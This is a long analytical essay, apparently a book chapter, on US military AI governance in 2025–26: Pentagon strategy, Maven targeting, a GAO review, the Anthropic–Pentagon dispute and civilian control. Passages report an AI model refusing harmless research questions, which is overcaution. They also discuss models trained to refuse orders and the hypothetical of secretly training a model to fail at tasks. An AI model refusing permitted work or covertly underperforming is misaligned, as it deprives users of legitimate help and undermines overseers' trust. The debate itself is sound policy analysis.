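The Pentagon has relied on softer guidance for AI outside weapons. In February 2020 it adopted five ethical principles, under which military AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. "Governable" means that people can switch off a system if it behaves in ways they did not intend. A 2021 memo added six "Responsible AI tenets" for putting the principles into practice. They cover governance, users' trust, development and purchasing, requirements, cooperation with allies and others, and the workforce, and call for real-time monitoring. In 2022 the Pentagon divided this work into 64 efforts.

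On 9 January 2026 Hegseth signed a strategy with a different emphasis. The memo, from the Department of War (2026), tells the armed forces to become "AI-first" and orders officials to

- start seven flagship projects, one of them to develop AI agents for managing battles, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution"
- get the newest commercial models to the forces within 30 days of their public release
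- put "any lawful use" language into contracts for AI services within 180 days, a clause at the centre of the Pentagon's dispute with the AI company Anthropic
- set up a monthly Barrier Removal Board that can waive any requirement not set by statute.

The strategy lists testing and certification among the possible "blockers" to rapid use. It requires measurements of speed, usage, effect on missions and the "objectivity" of models, but none specifically of mistaken targets. It does not mention Directive 3000.09 or the six tenets. Both are department policy, not statute, so the board's power to waive requirements seems to extend to them.

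Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, is responsible for setting up the board. Under Directive 3000.09, he also oversees standards for testing autonomous weapons and is one of the three people who approve them for development. In August 2025, the Pentagon also put its Chief Digital and AI Office under him. The office had previously reported directly to the deputy secretary, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD's Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)*. The same official is therefore responsible for removing delays and for several of the checks that cause them, although he cannot approve a weapon alone.

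In May 2025 Hegseth also cut the staff of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation from 94 to 46, saying that the office duplicated other work. Congress created the office in 1983 to test weapons independently of the people buying them. Directive 3000.09 relies on it to judge whether autonomous weapons under the office's oversight have passed realistic tests.

### The case for speed

Hegseth's case starts from competition with China, whose army is buying AI from private companies. The strategy states that in such a race "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where alignment means how closely a system does what its users intend. If cautious officials take two years to approve a model, soldiers are left with worse software than a student can use at home, and perhaps worse than the enemy's. *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military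 Power* (Annett and Giordano, 2026) reports that Michael believes the Pentagon has historically used too little AI. He told GovCIO Media & Research that "speed defines victory in the AI era" (*Hegseth Unveils 'Wartime Footing' for Military AI in Strategy Document*). In a speech published by Air University, Hegseth called slow testing and contracting "operational risks", because equipment that arrives too late can also lead to deaths.

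Moving fast can make a system safer in some ways. The strategy calls for units to try software in the field, report problems within days and receive a corrected version soon after, whereas a slow programme can leave a known fault in place for years. More automation might also prevent some long-standing kinds of mistake. Targeting specialists told Bloomberg that software could compare a proposed target with public maps and flag anything odd for a person to check. A crew facing dozens of incoming drones may also have no time to decide about each one itself.

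The case also rests on democratic authority, since voters elected the president, the Senate confirmed his secretary, and both are entitled to accept more risk than their predecessors did. Officials who used reviews to stall a lawful policy they disliked would be shirking in Feaver's sense. Andrew Mapes, a senior official in the AI office, defended the office's move under Michael on practical grounds, telling Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026) that it let the office work much more quickly.

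These are good reasons to shorten procedures and start trials early, but they do not justify knowing less about what happens afterwards. A unit that gets a new model every month is using software that last year's tests did not cover, so faster updates make monitoring more important. The Pentagon has still kept moving quickly. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that by early December, two months after Hegseth proposed the command, an internal memo had set near-term deadlines for establishing it.

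### Maven and the war with Iran

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 because its drones were recording more video than analysts could watch. The project trained software to pick out vehicles, buildings and people. It has since grown into the Maven Smart System, a decision-support system from the software company Palantir that brings satellite images, drone video and intelligence reports together on one map. In outline, a target passes through it like this:

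1. Software marks an object that resembles something on the military's list, such as a missile launcher.
2. An analyst checks the detection against other intelligence.
3. An officer nominates the object as a target, and the software proposes aircraft or missiles that could hit it.
4. A commander, with legal advice where the rules require it, approves or rejects the strike.

AI can make targeting much faster. In 2024, researchers at Georgetown University reported that an American corps using Maven in exercises had roughly matched the targeting work of the 2003 Iraq war with about 20 people, compared with 2,000 during the war.

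The United States and Israel launched their first strikes on Iran on 28 February 2026. At a hearing that September, Steve Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, spoke of "1000s of strikes" and asked how far the Pentagon was checking their accuracy, Military Times reported. Congress can learn little about AI's part in the strikes from their total number. To judge that, it would need to know how many targets the software proposed, how many of those targets were rejected by officers, and how many turned out to be wrong.

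The worst known error came on the first day, when a Tomahawk cruise missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. UN and Iranian officials say the strike killed at least 168 people, more than 100 of them under 12. American military investigators said that US forces had probably carried it out. The school had its own website and was less than 100 yards from a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. It had been inside the base's perimeter until a wall separated them sometime between 2013 and 2016.

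Nobody has established that AI contributed to the strike. More than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon on 12 March whether Maven had helped identify the school as a target, and by the September hearing the Pentagon had not released its findings. The site's history suggests that someone may have relied on old intelligence listing the building as part of the base, which could have happened without AI. Software could still have contributed by passing the old entry along quickly or by leaving people less time to question it. Investigators could presumably tell these possibilities apart, but only if the Pentagon kept a record of what the system recommended and what reviewers saw.

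The hearing took place before the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a bipartisan group of House members that cannot itself pass legislation. Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, told the commission that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control". A person may be formally responsible for a strike without having the time, information or authority to refuse it. An officer who must clear 60 recommendations in an hour has one minute for each, which may be enough to read the screen but probably not to learn that a building marked as a barracks is now a school.

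Another witness, Joseph Chapa, a former officer who studies military ethics, said that in statistical AI a small change in the input can produce a very different output, and that people may be unable to reconstruct afterwards how a complex system reached a recommendation. Feldstein warned against blaming the software for everything. If commanders decide beforehand to accept a certain number of civilian deaths for a given target, he said, the machine is working within limits that people set.

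In April the Pentagon approved, but did not publish, new targeting guidance that anticipates a larger role for AI. Bloomberg obtained the document, and its account appears in NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The guidance describes a shift from people starting actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", and says future wars may require completely autonomous systems. It also warns commanders not to rely too heavily on AI and leaves them responsible for obeying the law of war. A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. The reply does not contradict the guidance, which is about the future. However, the latest public version dates from 2018, so voters cannot follow the change for themselves.

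### The GAO report of October 2026

GAO published the most detailed outside look at these projects on 14 October 2026. Its investigators surveyed 10 officials who were working on 10 AI weapons and tools, out of more than 300 in development at the Pentagon. The tools' tasks included identifying targets, processing surveillance and improving tactical decisions. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, an NPR story, gives the main answers:

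| What the officials told GAO | Number out of 10 |
|---|---|
| Their team had identified risks in using the system in operations | 6 |
| The system's requirements were not aligned with the Responsible AI tenets | 4 |
| They did not know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously after deployment | 3 |

Most of the teams had taken at least first steps to follow the tenets, and some projects were at an early stage. ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing* describes the respondents as 10 parts of the department, each answering about one use of AI. GAO selected the 10 cases, so readers cannot conclude from them that 40% of all 300 projects depart from the tenets.

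The six reports of risk are the least worrying of these answers, because a team that has found risks has at least looked for them. The other four may have safer systems or may have looked less carefully. It is a clearer warning that three officials did not know about monitoring. A system can pass its tests and then fail when the enemy changes tactics, and without monitoring, the Pentagon may learn of the failure only after it has caused damage.

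The tenets are also easy to neglect. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, told NPR that they come from a memo rather than a department instruction. People in the Pentagon understood that they were important, but a programme manager can fall short of them without breaking a rule.

In February 2026, the Responsible AI Division, which helps others apply the tenets, had filled 3 of its 10 authorized posts. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026) adds that 29 of the 64 efforts planned in 2022 remained incomplete in April. Officials said they were unlikely to fill the vacant posts while the AI office was reorganizing under Michael. A working council on responsible AI did not meet between late 2024 and August 2025 because the division was busy with guidance on generative AI and government-wide work on AI risks. Four parts of the department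 told GAO that they had run into problems during this gap that joint work could have eased. The council still has no charter defining roles or how often it meets.

GAO recommended that the Pentagon write the charter and deal with the division's staffing. The Pentagon agreed to both but had done neither by 22 October, and it did not answer when NPR asked about its schedule. GAO also urged Congress to order the Pentagon to carry out earlier recommendations, including one to put someone in charge of identifying its AI workforce. The Pentagon had only partly accepted the workforce recommendations when GAO made them in *Artificial Intelligence*.

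A request in a Senate committee report led to the GAO review, officials answered GAO's questions, and the public learned that seven of ten posts were unfilled. But GAO can only recommend changes, and the department decides whether to make them. In Feaver's terms, Congress has a means of detection here but no penalty, which it would have to add by law or through the budget.

### The offices that track civilian harm

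The Pentagon made deeper cuts to the offices that study harm to civilians, which would play a large part in determining whether AI contributed to a mistaken strike. In 2018, Congress required the department to put a senior civilian official in charge of policy on civilian casualties, and in 2022 it required the department to run a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence. An action plan from August 2022 set out 133 steps under 11 objectives, including training staff to resist their own biases and building a shared database of incidents.

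A report of 13 May 2026 by the DoD Inspector General (2026) describes what happened to the plan. By February 2025 the department had mostly met seven objectives and partly met the other four. That month the acting under secretary for policy and the Secretary of the Army, both civilians, each proposed that Hegseth close the center or cut it heavily. In May the Pentagon asked Congress to repeal the law that requires it. Hegseth had announced no decision by April 2026, but by then the programme's steering committee had stopped meeting, the Army had ended funding for the database, and many of the staff had left or moved to other work. One combatant command had lost most of its civilian-harm staff by March 2025.

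Some of the delay predated Hegseth. The inspector general found that hiring had been slow and that the steering committee did not assign responsibility for each step until December 2024. But the committee's earlier failings do not explain why the department stopped paying for a database due to begin operating in October 2025.

Officials in the Joint Staff and the combatant commands warned that the cuts would raise the risk of civilian deaths and failed strikes, waste munitions and reduce commanders' knowledge of the battlefield. The military side of the Pentagon was divided, however. The Joint Staff's vice director maintained, in response to the inspector general, that the department was still meeting its legal duties. Civilian appointees chose to reduce oversight, and the military complied, some of it under protest.

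The two groups of civilians in charge of the military disagree about what the law requires. The inspector general wrote that the department "may not comply" with its own civilian-harm policy, which federal law requires it to have. Elbridge Colby, the under secretary for policy, partly agreed with the inspector general's recommendations but rejected the need for a plan to ensure compliance. Just Security attributes this difference to opposing views of the law. The Pentagon told Stars and Stripes (2026) that it was reviewing the programme and remained committed to meeting "all relevant statutory requirements". Army Times (2026) reported that Representative Adam Smith, the senior Democrat on the House Armed Services Committee, told the Army's leader "You are in violation of the law right now on civilian harm" at a hearing that month.

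In a letter to Hegseth, Democratic lawmakers including Crow and Warren accused the administration of defunding civilian protection, "potentially in violation of federal law". The Intercept (2026) counts the dismissal of the military's top lawyers, who advise commanders on the law of war, among the same cuts. In September, three Democratic senators wrote separately that the government was putting adopting AI ahead of governing it. Don Bacon, a Republican congressman, also raised concerns about oversight at a hearing in May 2025, saying that the Pentagon had plenty of principles for AI but too little clarity about who was responsible for what.

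Letters and hearings do not bind the secretary. Congress could make funding conditional on compliance or write the tenets into law, but either step needs a majority in both houses and, usually, the president's signature. The Senate could refuse to confirm new appointees. The DoD Inspector General has kept working, and in May 2026 opened an evaluation of how Southern Command, which covers Latin America, selects and reviews its targets.

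At the September hearing, Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International USA proposed a smaller change, which would require the Pentagon to state in its annual report to Congress on civilian casualties whether AI contributed to an incident. The law already requires the report but does not specifically require that information.

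## The Anthropic dispute: who sets limits on military AI

In early 2026 Anthropic, a Pentagon supplier that makes the AI model Claude, refused to let the military use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon insisted that the military be allowed "all lawful uses". On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Hegseth declared the company a risk to national security. They said they were defending civilian control against a company that wanted a veto over the armed forces. Anthropic said it was only declining to sell something, as any business may.

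### What the contract allowed

*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), by Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, gives a detailed and largely undisputed history of Anthropic's dealings with the government. American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. The Pentagon began using Claude Gov, a version for national security customers, in March 2025, and that July it gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's usage policy for military customers allowed analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but had always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

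Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these prohibitions. It could not see what military users asked Claude, or alter a model or shut it down once the Pentagon had installed it. A monitoring tool scored requests for risk but could not block them, and Anthropic had no access to the scores. If an officer had broken the policy, Anthropic would probably not have known unless somebody told the company. The Pentagon's security agency had given Anthropic a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, while both prohibitions were in force.

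In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's internal AI platform, and the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction. Anthropic dropped most but kept two. From December to early March, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, exchanged draft clauses by email with Emil Michael, the under secretary who oversees the Pentagon's AI office. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough to kill without human supervision, and that AI enabled kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. He offered several times to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier.

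Government purchases of data are the clearest example of Amodei's point about the law. In 2021 the Defense Intelligence Agency told Senator Ron Wyden that it bought phone location data and did not think it needed a warrant. Analysts can follow only a few people by hand, but with software that combines such records they could follow millions, and each purchase might still be legal.

### The break

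At a meeting with Amodei on 24 February, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or he might instead obtain Claude without the restrictions by invoking the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to meet national defence needs. These threats are hard to reconcile, because one treats Anthropic as a danger and the other as indispensable. On 26 February Amodei announced that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree to the demand.

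Trump posted his order to the agencies on social media at 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, giving the Pentagon and others six months to phase out Claude. A little over an hour later, Hegseth directed his department to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk and announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. Taken literally, this would have stopped a firm that sold boots to the army from using Claude for its payroll. The government later conceded in court that no law gave him that power.

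In its reply to Hegseth, Anthropic promised to challenge any designation in court. Hegseth made the designation formal on 3 March. Amodei (2026) told customers in *Where things stand with the Department of War* that it covered only their use of Claude as a direct part of Pentagon contracts. Negotiations had not quite ended, since Michael emailed Amodei on 4 March that "we are very close here". By then the United States was at war with Iran, and the military was using Claude to support its operations there.

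### OpenAI's agreement

OpenAI also reached an agreement with the Pentagon on 27 February. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) quotes the main clauses and lists three red lines: no mass domestic surveillance, no directing autonomous weapons, and no high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scoring.

The clause on weapons is narrower than the red line. The Pentagon may use OpenAI's system "for all lawful purposes", but not to independently direct autonomous weapons where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". Directive 3000.09 does not require a person to approve each target, so the clause might not cover a weapon that has passed the directive's reviews. OpenAI says later changes cannot loosen the contract because it refers to laws and policies as they stood at the time. But the sentence on human control cites no date, unlike the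 sentence on testing, which cites the 2023 directive by date.

OpenAI relies more on how it delivers the software. Its models run only in the cloud, not on devices in the field, so it argues that they cannot power a fully autonomous weapon. This is persuasive for a drone that has lost its data link, but a connected drone could in principle take instructions from a distant data centre. OpenAI would then depend on its classifiers (programs that screen requests) and its security-cleared staff to notice such use.

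On 2 March, the two sides strengthened the surveillance terms by adding a ban on "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring" of Americans, including with purchased personal data. The ban addresses much of what worried Amodei, although the word "deliberate" leaves room for the military to gather information about Americans while looking for something else. The Pentagon also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would need a separate agreement.

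In a memo to staff obtained by the news site The Information, Amodei harshly criticized the deal and called its safety layer "safety theater". OpenAI told the government that it should not designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and asked the Pentagon to offer every AI company the same terms.

### Two courts and two laws

Hegseth had used two laws to exclude Anthropic, and the company challenged each in a different court on 9 March. One, a provision of the defence authorization law for 2011, lets the defence secretary keep suppliers out of sensitive systems to prevent sabotage. The other, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, gives federal agencies a similar power.

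| | Provision from the 2011 defence authorization law | Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit |
| Decision | For Anthropic, 27 August | For the Pentagon, 25 September, by two votes to one |
| Must the government fear hostile intent? | Yes | No |
| Did the government punish Anthropic's speech? | Yes | No |
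| Did it deny Anthropic a fair process? | Yes | No |

The Pentagon's case rested on a four-page memo by Michael. He argued that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during an operation if it felt the military had crossed a red line. He also wrote that the risk had grown as the company became "increasingly hostile" in the press. In court the government stopped defending the claim about changing Claude during an operation, because it had no evidence that Anthropic could reach a model already in use. It still argued that a future model might contain hidden flaws. Lin replied that the same was true of any supplier's AI, and that only its public criticism set Anthropic apart. She concluded that the government had punished the company for its speech.

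The appeals court asked a narrower question. According to the law firm Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the majority required only that Hegseth's judgment be reasonable. It resolved doubts about the 2018 law in the government's favour because national security was at stake. The majority did not dispute Lin's view that the older law requires a bad motive. The two decisions are therefore compatible in how they read the statutes, but conflict over whether the government violated the Constitution.

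The judges also drew different conclusions from the same two incidents. In one, Claude had refused to answer some questions from researchers at a government agency. In the other, according to Steptoe's description of the majority's reasoning, Anthropic had asserted that a potential military operation would break its terms. Lin found that the agency, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, had been using the ordinary commercial model, and that Anthropic had helped to fix the problem. On the operation, she found only that an unnamed executive had questioned Claude's use when speaking to a contractor. Amodei had then confirmed that Anthropic did not object. Lin's account is more specific on both incidents, and it makes them look like weak evidence that Anthropic was likely to obstruct a war.

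Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that the majority also thought Anthropic's influence over the model's training, and its theoretical ability to supply updates, were enough to create a risk. At the hearing in May, Judge Gregory Katsas had worried that the model was unpredictable, and Judge Neomi Rao had called it "a fundamental black box" (Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who later dissented, called Hegseth's decision "a spectacular overreach". Unpredictability is a reason for caution about Claude, but OpenAI's models are unpredictable too.

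The Pentagon can still keep Claude out of its contracts because the ruling in its favour stands. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The administration opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Morse thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

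Anthropic has survived the dispute. The company feared losing billions of dollars in revenue in 2026, but Lin blocked the broadest measures in March, and on 19 November the company listed its shares at a valuation of almost $2 trillion. The next day Michael told CNBC that the Pentagon was not using Claude for "war activities", according to Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Other parts of the government have meanwhile worked with Anthropic on Mythos, a model unusually good at finding security flaws in software.

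### The case that elected officials decide

Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". His argument does not depend on Anthropic being wrong about Claude, because under the democratic principle Blankshain describes, civilians are entitled to decide even when others know more. Voters can remove a president who decides badly, but they cannot remove Amodei. The Pentagon had also agreed to stay within the law, so in practice Anthropic's restrictions affected only legal uses.

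Someone also has to interpret the restrictions, sometimes quickly. It is not obvious how much surveillance counts as "mass" surveillance, or whether a weapon is fully autonomous if a person has four seconds to cancel its attack. If the supplier has a say in the answer, a commander may have to consult a company during a battle. Michael testified that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders said the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to a red line. Lin saw no other evidence that Anthropic wanted a role in operations. But if Michael's account is right, the offer of exceptions made the restriction more flexible while bringing the company's role closer to command. Under a flat prohibition, officers would at least have known in advance what they could not do.

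The problem is worse when the military depends on a company's product. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), a statement from the conservative America First Policy Institute, objected to the "operational uncertainty" that arises when a critical supplier keeps control over lawful military uses. Defence contractors also build Claude into their own products, so Anthropic's terms can spread to systems it never sold to the government. A modern weapon contains software and parts from many firms. If each firm added its own moral conditions, the military would have to fight under many different sets of private rules.

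These are strong reasons for the Pentagon to buy its AI elsewhere. They do not explain why a housing regulator should also stop using Claude, or why Hegseth tried to keep Anthropic from doing business with other private companies. Lin's order left the Pentagon free to choose its suppliers. If the aim was only to stop a vendor from limiting military operations, ending the contract would have been enough.

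### The case that a supplier may decline

Amodei accepted in his February statement that the government, "not private companies, makes military decisions", and claimed only the right not to take part in some of them. Harnly's example of the electrician illustrates the difference. An electrician who says beforehand that he will not wire a house in a way he thinks dangerous has turned down a job. In Feaver's terms, he shirks only if he takes the job and secretly does it differently. Anthropic stated its terms openly and offered to help its replacement. It would have shirked if it had accepted "all lawful uses" and then secretly trained Claude to fail at some of them.

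A manufacturer also knows things about its product that the customer does not. An aircraft maker sets the maximum speed and load at which its plane is safe, and nobody sees this as a challenge to the air force's authority. Amodei likewise said the restrictions came from Anthropic's knowledge of how its models fail.

That comparison suits autonomous weapons much better than surveillance. Amodei warned that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended, but his larger worry was that AI surveillance would work well and that the law had not caught up. That worry is a political judgement, on which an AI company has no special authority. Anthropic may still refuse on moral grounds, as a printer may refuse to print a government's propaganda.

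A rule that punished such refusals could also make military AI less safe. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* describes a brief in which 17 former officials, including Avril Haines, a former director of national intelligence, argued that no company can keep a promise to develop AI safely if "any safeguard DOD dislikes invites a supply-chain risk designation". Companies would have reason to hide their doubts about a model, when a careful buyer would want to hear them. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that retired senior officers and former civilian heads of the services also supported Anthropic in court.

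### The case for putting the limits in statute

Both arguments leave out Congress, which could write the limits into law. The phrase "all lawful uses" restrains the Pentagon only as much as the law does. Directive 3000.09 is only department policy, so without a statute the executive can change much of what is permitted on its own. If Anthropic's terms applied instead, a private company would set the limits, but only for its own models and only until the next contract. A statute would bind every supplier and every president until Congress changed it.

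Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, introduced a short bill of this kind, the AI Guardrails Act, in March 2026. It would restrict the Pentagon's use of AI to kill without human authorization or to monitor Americans, and it would keep AI from launching nuclear weapons. Congress has already passed reporting rules for autonomous weapons, but those rules do not prohibit any weapon.

The usual objection to statutes is that they become outdated. A law strict enough to ban drones from hunting people without supervision might also ban ships' guns from shooting down missiles, and Congress could take years to correct the mistake. Drafters can avoid some of this problem by exempting defences against incoming weapons, as the directive already does. Enforcement is harder. Congress required the Pentagon by law to run a centre for protecting civilians, but the department cut the programme anyway.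 A ban on mass surveillance would need inspectors with access to classified systems, or nobody outside the Pentagon would know whether the military was obeying it.

A statute expressly allowing fully autonomous weapons would also leave open whether a company must supply them, and Anthropic might still refuse. The Defense Production Act gives the government some power to compel companies to supply it, but it is unclear whether that power extends to making a company change its model or its terms. No court has had to decide this, because Hegseth never carried out his threat to use the Act.

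### A company compared with a disobedient army

Hegseth's word "veto" suggests a comparison with armies that resisted civilian governments. The Japanese army is a useful test of that comparison because it also exercised its veto by withholding something.

| | Japanese army, 1937 and 1940 | Anthropic, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Could the government dismiss it? | No | Yes, by ending the contract |
| What could it withhold? | An army minister, without whom no cabinet could govern | New models and support, but not models already installed |
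| Could the government go elsewhere? | No, only serving generals were eligible | Yes, OpenAI signed an agreement the same day |
| Did it have armed force? | Yes | No |

Anthropic's position was far weaker on every point than the Japanese army's in 1937. Hegseth told Amodei that he had many other vendors to choose from, whereas Ugaki had nobody but the army to ask for an army minister.

The availability of other suppliers matters most, and it could change. The Pentagon gave itself six months to remove Claude, which suggests that replacing it was not simple even with willing competitors. A model such as Mythos may also have abilities that no rival can match for a time. OpenAI wrote that several other leading AI companies generally share its red lines. If they all refused the same use, the government would have no alternative supplier, and their refusal would work much more like the Japanese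 army's veto. The government would still have options that Japanese prime ministers lacked, including passing new legislation and building its own model.

Training a model to refuse a use raises a different problem from forbidding that use in a contract. If only the contract forbids it, a soldier can still ask Claude for help and get an answer, and Anthropic can complain or end the contract if it finds out. A model trained to refuse stops the work when the soldier asks. It resembles an officer who will not carry out an order, except that nobody can court-martial it or argue with it about the law. It may also refuse harmless requests, as Claude did with the researchers' questions. Proposals to train military models to refuse unlawful orders would face the same difficulty.

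Unlike an officer, though, a model can be tested before it is deployed. The Pentagon and its cloud providers try each new version of Claude on tasks like those they plan to use it for, and they can reject it. An installed version does not change afterwards. These tests would catch a refusal that Anthropic had announced and most accidental ones, but they cover only the situations the testers think of.

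The two restrictions in Anthropic's contract were never of this kind, because the company could not enforce them technically. OpenAI says it keeps full control of its safety software, including classifiers it can update while the Pentagon is using the system. If that description is accurate, the Pentagon gave OpenAI more practical power to block a request during an operation than Anthropic ever had. In return, the Pentagon got a contract that lets it use the system for all lawful purposes.

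## How AI changes the means of civilian control

Governments control their armed forces by choosing and dismissing commanders, deciding what to pay for, monitoring what the forces do, seeking advice from people other than officers, and punishing disobedience. Soldiers can limit civilians by refusing an order or carrying it out slowly. AI affects all five means of control as well as soldiers' ability to resist, and the same software often makes officers easier to control and their civilian commander harder to restrain.

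### Appointments and money

A ruler who dismisses a general needs a capable replacement, and after a large purge there may be nobody as good. Software that does headquarters work could make purges less damaging. *The Machine Staff* (Richards and Arrington, 2026) describes a test at Nellis Air Force Base in Nevada in which an AI system drew up courses of action, the alternative plans that a staff prepares for its commander. A general working on similar trials told reporters in September 2025 that software had produced ten plans in about ten seconds, while human planners took sixteen minutes to produce three. He added that some of the software's plans would not have worked. A government that dismissed its planners because the software was faster would lose the people who could identify the unworkable plans.

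Governments can dismiss officers en masse without AI, but AI could make it easier to choose their successors for loyalty. In September 2026, Hegseth told junior leaders that 10% of the roughly 800 US generals and admirals had gone under his direction (Brooks, De Bruin and McLauchlin, *How Hegseth's Ideological Transformation Has Damaged the U.S. Military*, 2026). To vet replacements, a ministry could use AI to search years of officers' messages and evaluations, more than any human staff has time to read, for signs of dissent. The search would work equally well for finding officers who plan to defy lawful orders and officers who would refuse unlawful ones.

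Automation may also make a few people hard to dismiss. If only a dozen engineers understand the software that controls a drone fleet, a minister who distrusts them has nobody to replace them with.

Legislatures control armed forces partly through the budget, and this control works best when new capabilities are expensive and take years to buy. *AI on the Frontline* (Kreps, 2025) points out that early laser-guided bombs spent years in limited trials because of long testing cycles and disputes between the services. Such delays were often wasteful, but they gave legislators several budget cycles to ask questions. AI can instead arrive as an update to equipment the legislature has already paid for. A force that installed a new model every month would change its software twelve times between annual budgets.

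AI could also strengthen the power of the purse. The Pentagon failed its first eight department-wide audits, from 2018 to 2025, partly because its many accounting systems hold inconsistent records. Software is good at matching millions of such records. But an audit matters less where the army has its own income, as in Pakistan, where foundations linked to the military own banks, fertilizer plants and cement works.

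### Advice

When generals present the options in a way that favours the one they want, a defence minister could ask a capable AI model which options they left out, or use it to test their claim that a plan is impossible. Ministers have rarely had an alternative source of military advice that was quick and did not depend on officers' goodwill.

The minister's model is a rival source only if it has independent information. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026), in *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement*, warn of automation bias, the habit of deferring to a machine's recommendation without judging it. They also warn of algorithmic monoculture, in which everyone relies on the same model and nobody has a different enough view to notice its errors. If the minister, the commander and the inspector all consult one model running on the army's data, their agreement is little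 stronger evidence than one opinion.

With AI, officers can also frame the options earlier, by deciding which data the software receives and what it should optimize. A minister in a briefing can ask a general why he dropped an option, but will find it much harder to notice that nobody gave the model the figures that would have made the option look good.

### Monitoring and punishment

In Feaver's model, officers follow their own preferences when the gain exceeds the expected punishment. With AI it helps to split the chance of detection into two parts, because civilians have to notice that something went wrong and then trace it to a person. The military shirks when

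*gain from shirking > chance of noticing × chance of tracing × punishment*

Suppose again that officers gain 2 from shirking and that the punishment is 10. Without AI, civilians notice 30% of violations and can trace 90% of those to whoever gave the order. The expected punishment is 0.3 × 0.9 × 10 = 2.7, so officers comply. An AI system that keeps records raises the chance of noticing to 60%, but so many people and programs contribute to each decision that civilians can trace only 30% of the violations they notice. The expected punishment falls to 0.6 × 0.3 × 10 = 1.8, so officers shirk even though civilians notice twice as many violations. If the records also show who changed the settings and who approved the result, and tracing rises to 70%, the expected punishment is 4.2 and officers comply again.

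Good logs of military AI systems could help civilians a great deal with oversight. Armies have mostly reported on themselves, in documents that officers write after the event. Software can record each recommendation as it happens, along with the model version, the data it used, the person who approved it and how long that person spent reviewing it. An inspector might learn, for example, that a unit approved 400 targets at an average of eight seconds each, a detail that officers would probably leave out of their own reports.

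The logs must be stored where officers cannot edit them, and someone has to read them. If a system produces 1,000 recommendations a day and inspectors can examine 20 properly, they review only 2% of them. Other software could screen the rest, but the inspectors would then need a way to check that software. Some of the officials GAO surveyed did not know whether anyone would do this monitoring.

Tracing responsibility for a failure is difficult even with older and simpler machines. In March 2003 an American Patriot battery near the Iraqi border shot down a British Tornado aircraft, killing both crew members, after the system classified it as an incoming missile. British investigators found that the battery's crew had about a minute to decide. They also found faults in the classification rules, the crew's training and probably the aircraft's own identification equipment. A different person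 or organization was responsible for each fault, and none intended the result.

A developer can retrain or withdraw a faulty model, but the model has no career or liberty to lose, so any punishment meant to deter has to fall on a person. *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* (Filler, 2026) begins with Admiral Hyman Rickover's 1961 testimony that someone who delegates responsibility still has it. The easiest person to punish is usually the operator who pressed the button. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish called such people a "moral crumple zone" because they absorb the blame for a system they barely controlled. Punishing them deters very little if they had four seconds to decide. Punishing someone who had time to choose, such as the commander who set the weapon's limits or the official who waived its tests, would be more useful.

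### Lipsky's two alignment problems

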